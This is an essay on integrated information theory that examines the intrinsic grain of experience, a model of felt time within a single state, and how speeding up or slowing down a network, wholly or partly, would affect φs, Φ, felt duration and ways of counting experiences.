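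The best-known experimental test of IIT has little bearing on its grain. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a study designed with proponents of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The consortium showed 256 people images for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds, and recorded their brain activity with fMRI, magnetic sensors and implanted electrodes. Activity in the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did, as IIT's proponents had predicted. They had also predicted sustained synchrony between areas there, but the consortium did not find it.

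Half a second contains about 17 grains of 30 ms, or five of 100 ms. Either grain would lead one to expect a response that lasts as long as the image, and the consortium did not compare the two. The missing synchrony counts against IIT's proposals about how the cortex supports vision, but it does not favour one grain over another.

### Felt time as a structure in a single state

If each experience depends on a state of about 30 ms, it is hard to see how anyone can hear a melody, which lasts much longer. Comolatti and colleagues argue in detail that felt time is a static structure within a single state.

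The researchers first describe how the present feels. It contains "moments", and each moment seems to point away from itself, from the now towards what they call the "then". Longer moments include shorter ones, neighbouring moments overlap, and overlapping moments combine into longer ones. They aim to find a network whose causes and effects are organised in the same way.

Their model of a directed grid is a row of seven units, A to G, with A at the "then" end and G at the "now" end. Influence runs mainly from G towards A, because each unit influences its neighbour on the "then" side with a weight of 0.6, its other neighbour with a weight of 0.1, and itself with a weight of 0.3. Given its neighbours' present states, a unit in the middle of the row keeps its own present state with a probability of 0.73. Reversing the state of its neighbour on the "now" side lowers this probability to 0.45,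 while reversing the other neighbour lowers it only to 0.69.

Signals from the ear reach the row through a second set of seven units, which the researchers place outside the complex. This second set works as a delay line. A signal enters next to G and moves towards A, and each position sets the state of the unit beside it. If each step takes 30 ms, the row holds a trace of the last 210 ms. In the example state, only D and G are ON, which means that one note is sounding now and another sounded three steps, or about 90 ms, earlier.

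A delay line alone would not explain the feeling of time, because only an observer who already understood time could read its order as "earlier" and "later". The researchers therefore calculate what the row specifies for itself. It has 127 possible subsets of units, and 79 of these have causes and effects that do not reduce to those of their parts. Three examples show the pattern:

| Subset | Units in its cause | Units in its effect |
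|---|---|---|
| C, D, E, F | D, E, F | C, D, E |
| B, C, D, E | C, D, E | B, C, D |
| B, C, D, E, F | C, D, E, F | B, C, D, E |

In each case the cause lies nearer to the now and the effect nearer to the then. Comolatti and colleagues identify this asymmetry with the way a moment points away from itself. The cause of the five-unit subset BCDEF covers all the units in the cause and effect of CDEF, and its effect covers all those in the cause and effect of BCDE. The longer moment therefore includes two shorter ones, CDEF towards the now and BCDE towards the then. These two together make up the longer moment, and they overlap in C, D and E, which also form a subset with its own cause and effect.

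In the same approach, a moment feels longer if it includes more of the smallest moments, so felt duration depends on how many of these the structure contains, not on how long the state persists. In the group's earlier account of felt space, the connections run equally in both directions and the causes and effects of a subset cover the same units, so space feels extended but does not flow.

This account replaces one from 2015, in which Tononi and Koch suggested that successive experiences occupy separate, non-overlapping windows, so that the stream of consciousness is a series of snapshots. Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan, in *In search of lost time*, argue that this makes continuity an illusion, which is hard to reconcile with IIT's claim that the structure of an experience is identical to a causal structure. They point out that having experiences one after another is not the same as experiencing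 succession. Someone who hears three beats separated by noise hears the beats as a sequence, although a series of snapshots would only alternate between beat and noise. They propose adding an axiom of time to IIT.

Comolatti and colleagues argue that each experience contains succession, which answers the objection that the theory treats flow as an illusion. They also drop the idea of separate windows. In principle the complex specifies a new structure at every micro update, but most of these structures are nearly identical because neurons change state much more slowly. The researchers reject an axiom of time because an experience can lack any sense of flow.

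Part of Singhal and colleagues' objection still holds, because three beats half a second apart do not fit into 210 ms. Comolatti and colleagues chose that figure for convenience, and they predict that the extended present lengthens in proportion to the number of units in the row. At 30 ms per unit, a present of three seconds would need 100 units and James's 12 seconds would need 400. For anything longer than one extended present, the theory needs memory or some other link between one present and the next, because IIT's relations hold only within a single structure.

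The main difficulty is still the lack of evidence for such rows in the brain. Comolatti and colleagues suggest looking in the parts of the cortex that respond to sound, speech and music. A row would also have to belong to the complex, and only a calculation of φs could establish that. The researchers assume both this membership and the 30 ms grain in their model. Their calculation shows that a directed row has a structure resembling felt time, but it cannot show that anyone feels that structure. They also focus on subsets of adjacent units, which make up less than a third of the 79, and say little about what the others would contribute to the experience.

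If researchers found these rows, the account would predict that stimulating the now end makes a sound seem to happen at that instant, while stimulating the then end makes it seem to have happened slightly earlier. It would also predict that the neural basis of a whole experienced phrase is present in a single state of about 30 ms. A theory in which felt time unfolds along with brain activity would instead require a sequence of neural events as long as the phrase.

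## A network run a thousand times faster in every part

Suppose engineers build a copy of a neural network in which everything happens a thousand times faster. Signals travel and units respond faster, random errors come more often, and connections strengthen or weaken in a thousandth of the time. The surroundings also run a thousand times faster, so inputs keep their timing relative to the network. If any of these processes kept its old pace, the speed-up would be only partial.

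IIT's definitions imply that the faster copy has the same φs, cause–effect structure and Φ as the original in every corresponding state. Its intrinsic grain contains the same number of updates but lasts a thousandth as long. Marshall and colleagues do not discuss speeding a system up, so this is an inference from the definitions they use.

### The argument in updates

If an experimenter set the faster copy to each of its possible states, the probabilities for the next state would be the same as in the original. The two networks therefore have the same transition probability matrix (TPM), and so the same φs.

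The search for the intrinsic grain doesn't depend on durations in seconds either, because it uses only micro updates, micro states and values of φs. Every candidate system in the original has a counterpart in the copy with the same φs, so the same candidate is selected in both. The cause–effect structure and Φ follow from the selected system's TPM and state, so they are also the same.

IIT never divides φs by time. If φs were a rate, like the bits per second that a cable carries, the two-unit network used to introduce it, which has 0.76 ibits by the older formula, would have 760 ibits per second with millisecond updates and 760,000 with microsecond updates. The copy also visits each state more often, but this does not affect φs, because Albantakis and colleagues give all possible states equal weight, however often an observer would see each one.

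Marshall and colleagues hold that a micro physical system "is just its TPM". On this view, it is hard to argue that two networks with the same TPM differ physically because one is faster, or that consciousness might depend on the difference. Marshall and colleagues also now describe macro units as groupings "over units" and "over updates" rather than "over space" or "over time", because their framework does not require spacetime to be fundamental. A critic can reject this view of physics and claim that speed is a further property relevant to consciousness, but that claim would be an addition to IIT, since the computed values are still equal.

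Relativity provides a natural case in which every process changes speed together. A traveller moving at 99.99995% of the speed of light relative to Earth ages one second for every thousand that pass on Earth. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *Welfare and felt duration* (2023) that all observers agree on how long a pain lasts by the sufferer's own clock. Few people would expect the traveller's experience to fade or intensify because of the motion, and IIT gives no reason to expect it. This case is simpler than a fast network on Earth, because the traveller's atoms slow down along with everything else.

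### The argument in continuous time

In many physical models, units can switch at any moment instead of in steps. Such a model has a matrix Q, which lists the rate per second at which the network jumps from each state to each other state. The table of probabilities after an interval Δ is

P(Δ) = exp(QΔ),

where exp is the matrix exponential, which takes into account every sequence of jumps that could occur during the interval. Running the network k times faster multiplies every rate by k, so the copy's table is

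exp(kQΔ) = P(kΔ).

The copy's table for any interval is the original's table for an interval k times longer. If one treats the interval as an update and calculates φs from the table, the copy's φs at Δ equals the original's at kΔ. The whole curve of φs against the interval therefore shifts towards shorter intervals, and a peak at Δ* moves to Δ*/k and keeps its height. The argument also covers macro units whose state depends on everything that happens during the interval, because each possible history of the original has an equally probable, compressed counterpart in the copy.

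If a unit flips between ON and OFF at random, on average 10 times a second, the probability of finding it in its starting state after Δ seconds is ½(1 + e^(−20Δ)), which is 0.774 after 30 ms. A copy sped up 1,000 times flips on average 10,000 times a second and reaches the same 0.774 after 30 µs. After 30 ms the copy has flipped about 300 times, and the probability is at chance level, 0.5. Someone who tested both units at 30 ms would find causal power in the first and practically none in the second, and might wrongly conclude that speeding up the unit had destroyed its causal power.

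Mayner and colleagues' revised formula for a single unit gives a curve with a clear peak:

| Interval, original | Interval, copy | Probability of the starting state | Revised φs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 3 µs | 0.971 | 0.043 |
| 10 ms | 10 µs | 0.909 | 0.137 |
| 30 ms | 30 µs | 0.774 | 0.369 |
| about 36 ms | about 36 µs | 0.744 | 0.427 (peak) |
| 100 ms | 100 µs | 0.568 | 0.104 |

Under the older formula, φs has no peak. It rises towards 1 ibit as the interval shrinks but never reaches it, so a shorter interval always scores higher. In continuous time, this unit would therefore have no intrinsic grain under this formula. Cases like this show why Tononi and Boly assume that physical change has a finest step.

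Continuous time also conflicts with another assumption. Marshall and colleagues require that, given the preceding state, the units update independently, so the probability of a joint state is the product of the units' separate probabilities. In a continuous model this holds only for vanishingly short intervals. Suppose that unit A flips at random, on average 10 times a second, and unit B copies A's state at random, on average 100 times a second. If both start OFF, the probability that both are ON after 30 ms is 0.154. This is higher than the product of their separate probabilities, 0.037, because B has often had time to copy A's new state.

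Strictly, φs is undefined for such a table. When Marshall and colleagues build the TPM of a macro system, they calculate each unit's probabilities separately and multiply them, which discards correlations of this kind. One could do the same here. That choice would affect the values of φs but not the scaling, because the copy has the same correlation at 30 µs as the original has at 30 ms.

### What a finest interval would change

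The argument in terms of updates requires the copy's micro updates to be a thousand times shorter too. But if one shortest interval applies to everything in the physical world, building a faster network cannot shorten it. The peak in φs then cannot move to a grain shorter than that interval.

Suppose the shortest interval is 1 µs and the original network has an intrinsic grain of 30 ms.

| Speed relative to the original | Where the peak would lie | Micro updates in the grain |
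|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 30 s | 30,000,000 |
| 1 | 30 ms | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 µs | 30 |
| 30,000 | 1 µs | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 µs | impossible |

At a factor of 100,000, the grain would have to be shorter than one update. For the flipping unit, an interval of 1 µs in the copy then corresponds to 100 ms in the original, so the copy's φs is at most 0.104, about a quarter of the peak value. Acceleration beyond the limit therefore lowers φs. In a larger network, it might also change which set of units forms the complex, since φs could fall faster for some sets than for others.

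The copy can differ from the original before the network reaches the limit. At the original speed, a mapping can distinguish events 1 µs apart within the 30 ms window. When the network runs 1,000 times faster, events that were less than 1 ms apart in the original fall within a single micro update of the copy, so no mapping can separate them. If the original's best macro unit depended on such fine detail, the copy has no exact counterpart to it.

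If a network's grain is already one micro update, any acceleration can split it into separate units. In the two-unit network, each unit copies the other, so after two updates each is a slightly unreliable copy of its own earlier state. A network that completed both steps within one micro update would therefore have the TPM of two units that each copy only their own state. The accelerated pair has a φs of zero and splits into two separate units.

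The speed at which the limit starts to matter depends on the length of a micro update, which nobody has identified. If each micro update took a picosecond, as Comolatti and colleagues suppose for illustration, a grain of 30 µs would still span thirty million of them. Running the network 1,000 times faster would then leave peak φs practically unchanged, provided that peak φs did not depend on very fine detail.

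### A network run a thousand times slower

A shortest interval sets no such limit on how far a network can be slowed down, because a grain can contain any number of updates. If the network runs a thousand times slower, its peak moves from 30 ms to 30 seconds and stays the same height. The flipping unit would then change state about once every 100 seconds, and its revised φs would still peak at 0.427, at an interval of about 36 seconds.

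However, slowing a network can bring a peak in φs into the range of grains it can have. If the shortest possible interval is 1 µs, the network cannot have a grain of 0.1 µs, even if the formula would give a higher φs there. At a thousandth of the speed, that peak would move to 100 µs, which could then become the intrinsic grain.

The slow case has consequences that many people will find hard to accept. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) reviews objections to consciousness in digital systems, including the objection that physical time matters. Models of digital computation measure time in steps, regardless of how long each step takes. The philosopher Derek Shiller asks what would happen if a conscious computation ran on a clock so slow that centuries passed between steps, or if someone paused it for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience.

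Campero and colleagues treat this as a puzzle for computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on computational organisation. IIT's proponents reject that view, but their theory faces the same puzzle because time in IIT is also counted in steps. If each 30 ms grain of a brain lasted a millennium instead, a minute of experience would take two million years. By the argument above, each state would still have the same Φ and the same character. The sliding window would assign the network a macro state at every micro update, which suggests that experience would be continuous instead of coming in brief flashes centuries apart.

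A pause differs from a uniform slowdown, in which the units still influence one another, but only over very long intervals. While the network is paused, changing the state of one unit makes no difference to the others, so the network as a whole has a φs of zero at every grain shorter than the pause, and IIT implies that it has no experience. When it restarts from the stored state, it has the cause–effect structure it would have had without the pause, and nothing in that structure marks the gap.

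### Effects on the amount of consciousness

Whether a faster network has "more consciousness" depends on what one measures and whether one compares equal stretches of clock time or equal sequences of states. If no shortest interval intervenes, a speed-up of 1,000 times has these effects:

| Measure | In one hour of clock time | Over the same sequence of states |
|---|---|---|
| φs in each state | same | same |
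| Φ in each state | same | same |
| Number of changes of state | 1,000 times more | same |
| Φ added once for every change of state | 1,000 times more | same |
| Φ multiplied by clock time | same | a thousandth |
| Felt duration within each state | same | same |

IIT defines Φ only for a single state. The totals in the fourth and fifth rows are possible extensions, and a fast network has more consciousness per hour under only one of them.

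The definition of Φ doesn't settle the choice, because each successive state specifies its own structure and the formula doesn't combine them. A rule for adding them over time would presumably need a basis in the axioms, from which IIT derives its other requirements. But Albantakis and colleagues exclude change, the passing of one experience into another, from the essential properties of experience. A single experience with nothing before or after it would satisfy all the axioms.

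### Counting experiences per second

Even the number of experiences per second is ambiguous, because a macro unit's window moves forward with every micro update. Suppose that micro updates last 1 µs, the intrinsic grain is 30 ms, and the complex changes its macro state on average 200 times a second. There are at least three ways to count the original's experiences, and they respond differently to a speed-up of 1,000 times:

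| One experience for every... | Original, per second | Copy, if micro updates still last 1 µs | Copy, if micro updates also become faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| micro update | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| separate 30 ms grain (30 µs in the copy) | 33 | 33,333 | 33,333 |
| change of macro state | 200 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The first count fits the idea that a complex specifies its structure again at every micro update. On this count, speeding up the network adds no experiences as long as the micro update stays the same length. The original repeats each structure about 5,000 times before its state changes, and the copy about five times, so the copy has more variety in the same number of experiences.

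The second count divides time into windows that do not overlap. The first window could start at any micro update, so the choice of starting point is arbitrary. The third count avoids this problem but ignores duration, so a state that lasts for a minute counts as one experience. The three counts differ by factors of thousands even for the original network, so the claim that a fast system has "more experiences per second" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the count.

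### Felt duration

Comolatti and colleagues argue that felt duration belongs to the structure of a single state. If they are right, a moment should feel just as long in the copy as in the original, and the copy would not experience its life as rushed. Mogensen similarly argues that time should seem to pass neither quickly nor slowly to any fast mind that perceives the world as it always has.

The speedup does change how felt time relates to clock time. In Comolatti and colleagues' model, a row of seven units holds a trace of the last 210 ms of sound. In a copy running a thousand times faster, the same row would hold 210 µs. A one-second note would fill about five successive extended presents in the original, but nearly 5,000 in the copy.

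If the copy's surroundings kept their ordinary pace, events would therefore unfold extremely slowly for it. A tone of 440 hertz would affect it as a tone of 0.44 hertz affects the original, far too low to hear as a pitch. The speed-up would be partial, because the inputs would change more slowly relative to the network. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues expect the grain of the brain's units to match the resolution of perception. If so, the copy's perception should become finer along with its grain, allowing it to distinguish events tens of microseconds apart.

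Mogensen distinguishes felt duration from judged duration, which is a person's belief about how much time has passed. In an hour of clock time, the copy would form memories of a thousand hours of its usual activity. If it estimated the time from those memories, it would judge that about six weeks had passed. Such a judgement can be far from the clock time even if each moment feels normal.

The copy's total felt time is harder to determine. Each state contains a whole extended present, and successive presents overlap. In the seven-unit model, a new 210 ms present begins every 30 ms, so adding up the presents would give seven seconds of felt time per clock second. Dividing by seven would correct for the overlap and give the copy 1,000 times as much felt time per hour as the original. But this correction assumes that felt time adds up across separate experiences, and the model describes only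 what one state contains.

### Whether faster minds have more experience

Philosophers have discussed amounts of experience without assuming IIT. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one. If they shared one, making a second copy of a brain in severe pain would add no pain, which he finds implausible. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state probably already occurs somewhere, so on that view nobody could cause new pain. Bostrom discusses duplicate brains and unreliable computers, not running speed, but his argument can be extended to it.

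One copy of a network running a thousand times faster could go through a thousand hours of the network's ordinary activity in one hour. A thousand copies at ordinary speed could do the same if each went through a different hour of it simultaneously. Both arrangements pass through the same states. Under IIT, the thousand ordinary copies are a thousand separate complexes, which agrees with Bostrom's view that duplicates have experiences of their own.

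Adding Φ once for every change of state gives the fast network and the thousand ordinary copies the same total. Multiplying Φ by clock time gives the copies a thousand times the fast network's total. Anyone who thinks it cannot matter whether the same states occur in sequence or side by side has a reason to prefer the first total. That reason comes from an intuition about experience, since IIT does not favor either total.

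Bostrom also considers computers with unreliable parts, and concludes that the quantity of an experience can vary while its quality stays the same, so that a system might have 0.85 of an experience. Φ cannot vary in this way, because it is a sum over the same structure that determines the quality. Speeding up the network therefore couldn't make an experience a thousand times greater in quantity without changing its quality, and could at most produce more experiences. For Bostrom, the quantity of experience also rises with the reliability of the parts and is greatest when they are fully deterministic, whereas by Mayner and colleagues' revised formula, φs is zero for a system whose every transition is certain.

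Electronic circuits can signal millions of times faster than neurons, so a digital copy of a brain could conceivably fit many lifetimes into a few hours. Mogensen reports that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2021, partly on these grounds, that digital minds could come to have most of the world's well-being. Their argument relies on the intuition that the value of a pleasure or pain depends on how long it feels rather than how long it lasts by the clock. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between these two measures as an open question.

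Mogensen argues that felt duration does not matter in itself, and he examines two theories of what it is. On the first, time seems to slow down, as people report after car accidents, when a person's thoughts speed up relative to the events they perceive. If a network and its surroundings speed up equally, this relative speed stays the same, so the theory gives no reason to expect extra felt time. The relative speed changes only if the surroundings keep their old pace. Even then, Mogensen argues, a pain of the same intensity is no worse merely because one's thoughts move faster while it lasts.

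The second theory, which the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defends, divides experience into discrete frames, each of which is one unit of felt time. A network sped up 1,000 times would have 1,000 times as many frames per hour, regardless of its surroundings. Mogensen describes an experiment that seems to support such frames, in which Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of vertical lines with small sideways offsets. Two opposite offsets cancelled each other out if they came within about 290–450 ms of each other. With offsets at 0, 330 and 490 ms, only the first two cancelled, although the second and third were closer together. This suggests that the visual system collects information in separate windows of roughly 450 ms rather than in one sliding window. Other researchers doubt that experience is discrete, and Mogensen notes that the psychologist Peter White reviewed the evidence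 and found it unpersuasive.

Frames of this kind would not follow from IIT, because its windows slide and its expected grain for the brain is about fifteen times shorter. They could still exist in a brain if the units of the complex changed state mainly at the end of each 450 ms window. Counting frames would then mean counting changes of macro state, and the copy would have 1,000 times as many per hour.

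Mogensen considers it more plausible than it first appears that clock time is the right measure, but he does not conclude that it is, and he thinks that neither kind of duration may matter fundamentally. An hour of pain in the original network would take 3.6 seconds in the copy. IIT implies that the pain would have the same character and the same Φ in each corresponding state. The two episodes are equally bad if badness is measured by the number of painful states, but the copy's is a thousandth as bad if it is measured by clock time.

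## A network in which only some parts run faster

Speeding up a real network usually leaves something at its old pace, such as a fixed delay in the wiring. Suppose a network consists of tightly linked groups joined by slower links, and engineers speed up everything inside the groups but not the links between them. The argument from the uniform case then fails, because it requires every process to change by the same factor. Marshall and colleagues do not discuss partial speed-ups, so the results below are inferences from their definitions.

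### Why the new table is not a rescaled copy

In this example, each unit responds on average 100 times a second to its neighbours in its own group and 10 times a second to units in other groups. The table gives the chance of at least one response within a given interval.

| Network | Interval | Response inside the group | Response across a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 ms | 0.632 | 0.095 |
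| Groups 10 times faster | 1 ms | 0.632 | 0.010 |
| Groups 10 times faster | 10 ms | nearly 1 | 0.095 |

The altered network matches the original within the groups at 1 ms and across the links at 10 ms. The two networks do not match in both places at any single interval, so the altered network's transition probability matrix (TPM) is not the original's TPM at a different interval.

In continuous time, let G contain the rates inside the groups and L the rates across the links. The original's table is exp[(G + L)Δ]. If the groups run k times faster, it becomes

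exp[(kG + L)Δ] = exp[(G + L/k)kΔ].

The right-hand side is the table for a network with the original groups but links k times slower, taken at an interval k times longer. A uniform change of speed does not change peak φs, so speeding up the groups has the same effect on φs as slowing down the links.

The same thing happens in the eight-gate network described earlier, which runs in discrete updates. Its grain is two updates long, and a signal spends one of them crossing between the halves. If only the gates inside each half ran ten times faster, the crossing would take ten of the new updates and the whole path would take eleven. Errors inside each half would then accumulate over eleven updates instead of two.

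### Why the fine and coarse values can move apart

A hypothetical network has four units in two pairs, all of them ON. On average, each unit copies its partner 50 times a second, copies the other pair 10 times a second, and flips at random about once every two seconds. One candidate for the complex is a single pair of micro units, with the other pair as a background that stays ON. Another is the whole network, with each pair treated as one macro unit because the two partners nearly always agree.

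The table shows each candidate's highest φs over all intervals, calculated with Mayner and colleagues' revised formula. Copying and random flips within the pairs speed up, but copying between the pairs does not.

| Speed inside the pairs | One pair of micro units | Two macro units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 (at 72 ms) | 0.23 (at 164 ms) |
| 4 | 0.14 (at 29 ms) | 0.16 (at 89 ms) |
| 5 | 0.15 (at 25 ms) | 0.14 (at 77 ms) |
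| 10 | 0.18 (at 14 ms) | 0.10 (at 50 ms) |

This calculation is rough because it compares only two candidates, holds the background fixed and places noise on one connection at a time. But the reasons for the two trends are general. In the original network, the other pair pulls both units of a pair towards ON whatever their partners do, which limits how much partners affect each other. In the faster network, this pull is weak over the time partners need to affect each other, so cutting the connection between them makes more difference. Cutting the links between pairs makes less difference, because random flips now scramble a pair's state before the slow links have passed it on.

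The fine candidate overtakes the coarse one somewhere between four and five times the original speed. Under integrated information theory (IIT), two complexes of two micro units each then replace the single complex of two macro units, so there are two experiences instead of one. Albantakis and colleagues computed a comparable break-up without any change of speed. Their network of six units had unreliable connections and a bottleneck through which all influence passed, and it condensed into one complex of two units and four of one unit each.

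Speeding up the links instead of the groups would push the network towards the coarse grain. A partial speed-up can also leave the grain unchanged if one candidate grain has sufficiently more integrated information than the others.

### A small change of speed and a new structure

The two values can also be nearly equal. Suppose, for illustration, that φs is 1.00 at the coarse grain and 0.95 at the fine grain. Engineers speed up the groups slightly, which raises the fine value to 1.05 and leaves the coarse value at 1.00. The φs of the complex has risen by only five per cent, but the complex now has different units, a different update grain and a different TPM. Under IIT, the whole cause–effect structure therefore changes, and the experience changes with it. Φ can jump by much more than φs because it can rise steeply with the number of units.

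If only one group in a network speeds up, the units elsewhere might keep their coarse grain, because Marshall and colleagues allow units of different grains in one complex. Each unit that changes grain would still do so in a single jump. A change of speed can also disqualify a group as a macro unit if some part of the group comes to have a higher φs than the whole.

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, question the principle behind such jumps, calling it debatable that a system's consciousness should depend on whichever grain maximises Φ at a given moment. The philosopher Kyumin Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, lists "fading and dancing qualia" among the theory's controversial implications. With dancing qualia, experience switches back and forth while behaviour stays the same. Engineers could produce this by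 repeatedly moving the groups' speed across the point where the two grains have equal φs. Each adjustment would alter the network's signals only slightly, so the network would probably report nothing unusual.

IIT's defenders can reply that the jump doesn't require a jump in the physics, because when several quantities change smoothly, which one is largest can still change suddenly. They can add that if experience must have one definite grain, it has no halfway state to pass through. The theory also already holds that two systems can behave identically but differ in consciousness.

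They can add that such changes also happen without a change of speed. Barrett and colleagues describe the borders of conscious systems as constantly shifting, because φs depends on the current state. A network near a crossing point might therefore change grain from one state to the next while running at constant speed. This makes the implication less specific to speed, but it also means that it arises in more cases.

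Near-ties between grains may be uncommon. In Marshall and colleagues' four-gate and eight-gate networks, the coarse grain scores so much higher on the older versions of φ that a slight change of speed would not reverse the order. However, the researchers chose those networks because they expected the coarse grain to score higher.

The abruptness is therefore not a contradiction in the theory. It counts against IIT mainly for people who think that a large change in experience should affect what the subject can notice or report. It is also unclear how large the change would be, because two grains with almost equal φs could have similar cause–effect structures or very different ones, and Marshall and colleagues did not work out the structures of their examples.

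### A fast network with ordinary input

A different mismatch arises if the whole network runs a thousand times faster but its surroundings do not. For any fixed state of the input, the network's TPM is still a rescaled copy of the original's, with the same φs, cause–effect structure and Φ in each state. But the input can behave differently during one grain.

The input is a background condition, so Marshall and colleagues calculate effects using its actual present state and causes using an average over its probable past states. A slow input hardly changes within one grain of a fast network, so its past state is almost certain.

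Suppose an input flips at random 10 times a second on average and is ON now. The probability that it was also ON one grain ago is 0.774 for the original, whose grain is 30 milliseconds, and 0.9997 for the copy, whose grain is 30 microseconds. (This ignores any further evidence from the network's own state.) Suppose also that the input affects the two-unit network used to introduce φs, so that A copies B correctly with probability 0.95 while the input is ON and 0.55 while it is OFF. In the cause calculation, A's average reliability is 0.86 in the original and 0.95 in the copy. The older formula gives a φs of 0.67 for the original and 0.88 for the copy. The revised formula gives 0.07 for both, because the effect calculation, which uses the input's present state, limits φs in each.

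When a grain spans several micro updates, the input must also belong to some macro unit's share of the background. Otherwise, Marshall and colleagues' method replaces all signals into the input unit with noise, including its influence on itself, so the input is no longer steady in the calculation.

The sequence of states changes more obviously. If the input changes every 300 ms, the original has ten grains to respond and the copy has 10,000. The copy can settle into the pattern the input produces and stay there, while the original may spend most of its time in transitional states. Both networks have the same possible states but spend different proportions of their time in each. Their average Φ over an hour can therefore differ, which does not happen when the surroundings speed up as well.

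Some states may never occur in the copy. In Comolatti and colleagues' model of felt time, two notes 90 ms apart can appear together in a row of seven units, but the copy's row holds only 210 µs of sound, so the two notes never appear together there. By that model, the copy could not hear an ordinary melody as a melody, although its connections would support the experience if the music were played a thousand times faster.

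### Ties for the highest value

At the speed where the grain switches, both grains have the same φs. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, raised the general problem of such ties for an earlier version of IIT. If a large part of the cortex and a few neurons within it tied for the highest value at different grains, the theory would give no reason to place the experience at one level rather than the other.

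A complex must have a higher φs than every system that overlaps it. Taken literally, this rule disqualifies both tied candidates and any weaker system that overlaps one of them. Some matter would then belong to no complex, which conflicts with Barrett and colleagues' reading that IIT divides all matter among conscious systems.

A tie caused by a change of speed is a minor problem, because it occurs only at one exact speed and the slightest disturbance breaks it. Ties caused by symmetry are harder to break. If three identical units are connected in the same way, and any two have a higher φs than all three together, the three overlapping pairs tie at every speed. A defender of the theory can reply that no three physical units are exactly alike.

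Most published work on ties concerns a different step of the calculation. In version 3.0 of the theory, the cause and effect of each subset of units are the past state and future state, of some set of units, that maximise integrated information. Krohn and Ostwald (2016) pointed out in *Computing Integrated Information* that several causes or effects can tie, which leaves Φ undetermined. For *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, Hanson and Walker (2023) wrote a program that follows every tied option instead of picking one.

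For an AND gate and an OR gate connected to each other, the program found 83 values of Φ, including zero. For a three-unit part of a yeast cell-cycle model, it found 244 values between 0.00 and 0.83; the published value was 0.09. Only one of the ten systems that Hanson and Walker tested had a single value of Φ. Three had both zero and positive values, so it is undecided whether they are conscious according to the theory.

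The values differ because tied causes can have different probability distributions, and version 3.0 uses the whole distribution in the next step. In the AND–OR example, two of the AND gate's possible causes, its own past state and the joint past state of both gates, tie with an integrated information of 1/6. In a simplified comparison that uses only this gate's cause and effect, choosing the joint states gives a Φ of 5/36, and choosing the gate's own states gives half that.

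Researchers have proposed several rules for breaking these ties:

- Choose the cause that involves the most units. Several tied causes may be equally large, as happens with three connected majority gates.
- Choose the one that involves the fewest. This has the same weakness.
- Add up the tied values. This gives a single number but discards the distributions, which version 3.0 needs to describe the quality of experience.
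- Reject all the tied causes and take the next best. Moon argues that if two causes are equally good, removing either one changes nothing, so neither makes a difference. Hanson and Walker object that this gives a Φ of zero to systems that are clearly integrated.

Moon proposed his rule only for causes and effects. If it also applied to grains, a network at the exact crossing speed would have its experience at a third grain, with a lower φs than either of the tied grains.

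Hanson and Walker also argue that ties become more common in larger systems, but their count looks mistaken. They divide n units of probability among n states and say that this allows at most n² distributions, because each unit has n choices. If the choices are independent, there could be up to nⁿ distributions, far more than n². With that figure, their argument no longer shows that ties are unavoidable. Their results for small systems do not depend on this count.

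Version 4.0 removes much of the problem for the choice of grain. It selects complexes by φs before calculating the causes and effects of their subsets, so a tie among those causes and effects can't affect whether a complex exists or at what grain. It could still affect Φ and the character of the experience. A tie can also arise within the calculation of φs, when a system specifies two effect states equally strongly. *System Integrated Information* (2022) reports one such case, in which both states give the same φs. In other cases the two states might give different values, and ties between overlapping systems or grains remain possible.

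### Whether the values are defined at all

Barrett and Mediano's objections are more basic than the problem of ties, because finding a maximum requires a definite value for every candidate. They also examined version 3.0 of the theory, and later changes address their objections to different degrees.

Version 3.0 compared probability distributions using a measure that depends on the distance between states. For units with more than two states, several distances are reasonable, with no obvious reason to prefer one. Version 4.0 avoids this problem because φs uses only probabilities and logarithms, and units have exactly two states. Barrett and Mediano also made the wider demand that the axioms permit only one formula. This demand still seems unmet, because Mayner and colleagues' 2026 revision of φs starts from the same axioms and can select a different grain.

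Continuous variables are also a problem for IIT, because it gives every possible state equal weight. A neuron's membrane voltage has no precise upper and lower limits, so no uniform distribution over its values exists. One can divide the voltage into discrete levels, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that the results stay bounded as the levels become finer. Marshall and colleagues' two-state rule prevents the results from growing without limit in this way, but it assumes that reality consists of finitely many two-state units at the finest grain, which is disputed.

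The objection that matters most for speed is that the formulas do not allow for memory. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a variable that moves up or down by one at random at each step, but is recorded only as ON when above a threshold and OFF otherwise. If it is just above the threshold, it has an even chance of turning OFF at the next step, but if it is ten steps above, it cannot. The chance of staying ON depends on where the variable is within the ON range, and that range has no upper limit over which to average. Taking a longer history into account doesn't help, because the results never settle.

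A partial speed-up can create memory in a network. Suppose a link takes 10 ms to carry a signal and each group also takes 10 ms to update. Each group's next state then depends on the other group's present state. If the groups become ten times faster, it depends on the other group's state ten updates earlier, so the groups' present states are no longer enough to predict their next ones. An analyst can remove this memory by treating points along the link as extra units. But it returns in any description that leaves those units out, and IIT has to compare such descriptions too. Barrett and Mediano note that one grain with memory is enough to leave the overall maximum undefined.

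Marshall and colleagues' framework allows a reply that was not available in 2019. It derives the macro table from the micro TPM, giving equal weight to every micro sequence behind a macro state, and not from how the macro units behave. If Barrett and Mediano's variable had only 100 possible positions above the threshold, the chance of turning OFF would be a definite 0.005, and with ten positions it would be 0.05. Memory at a coarse grain is then not a problem, provided that the finest level is finite and has no memory. The drawback is that the answer depends on the number of positions and not on how often the variable occupies each one.

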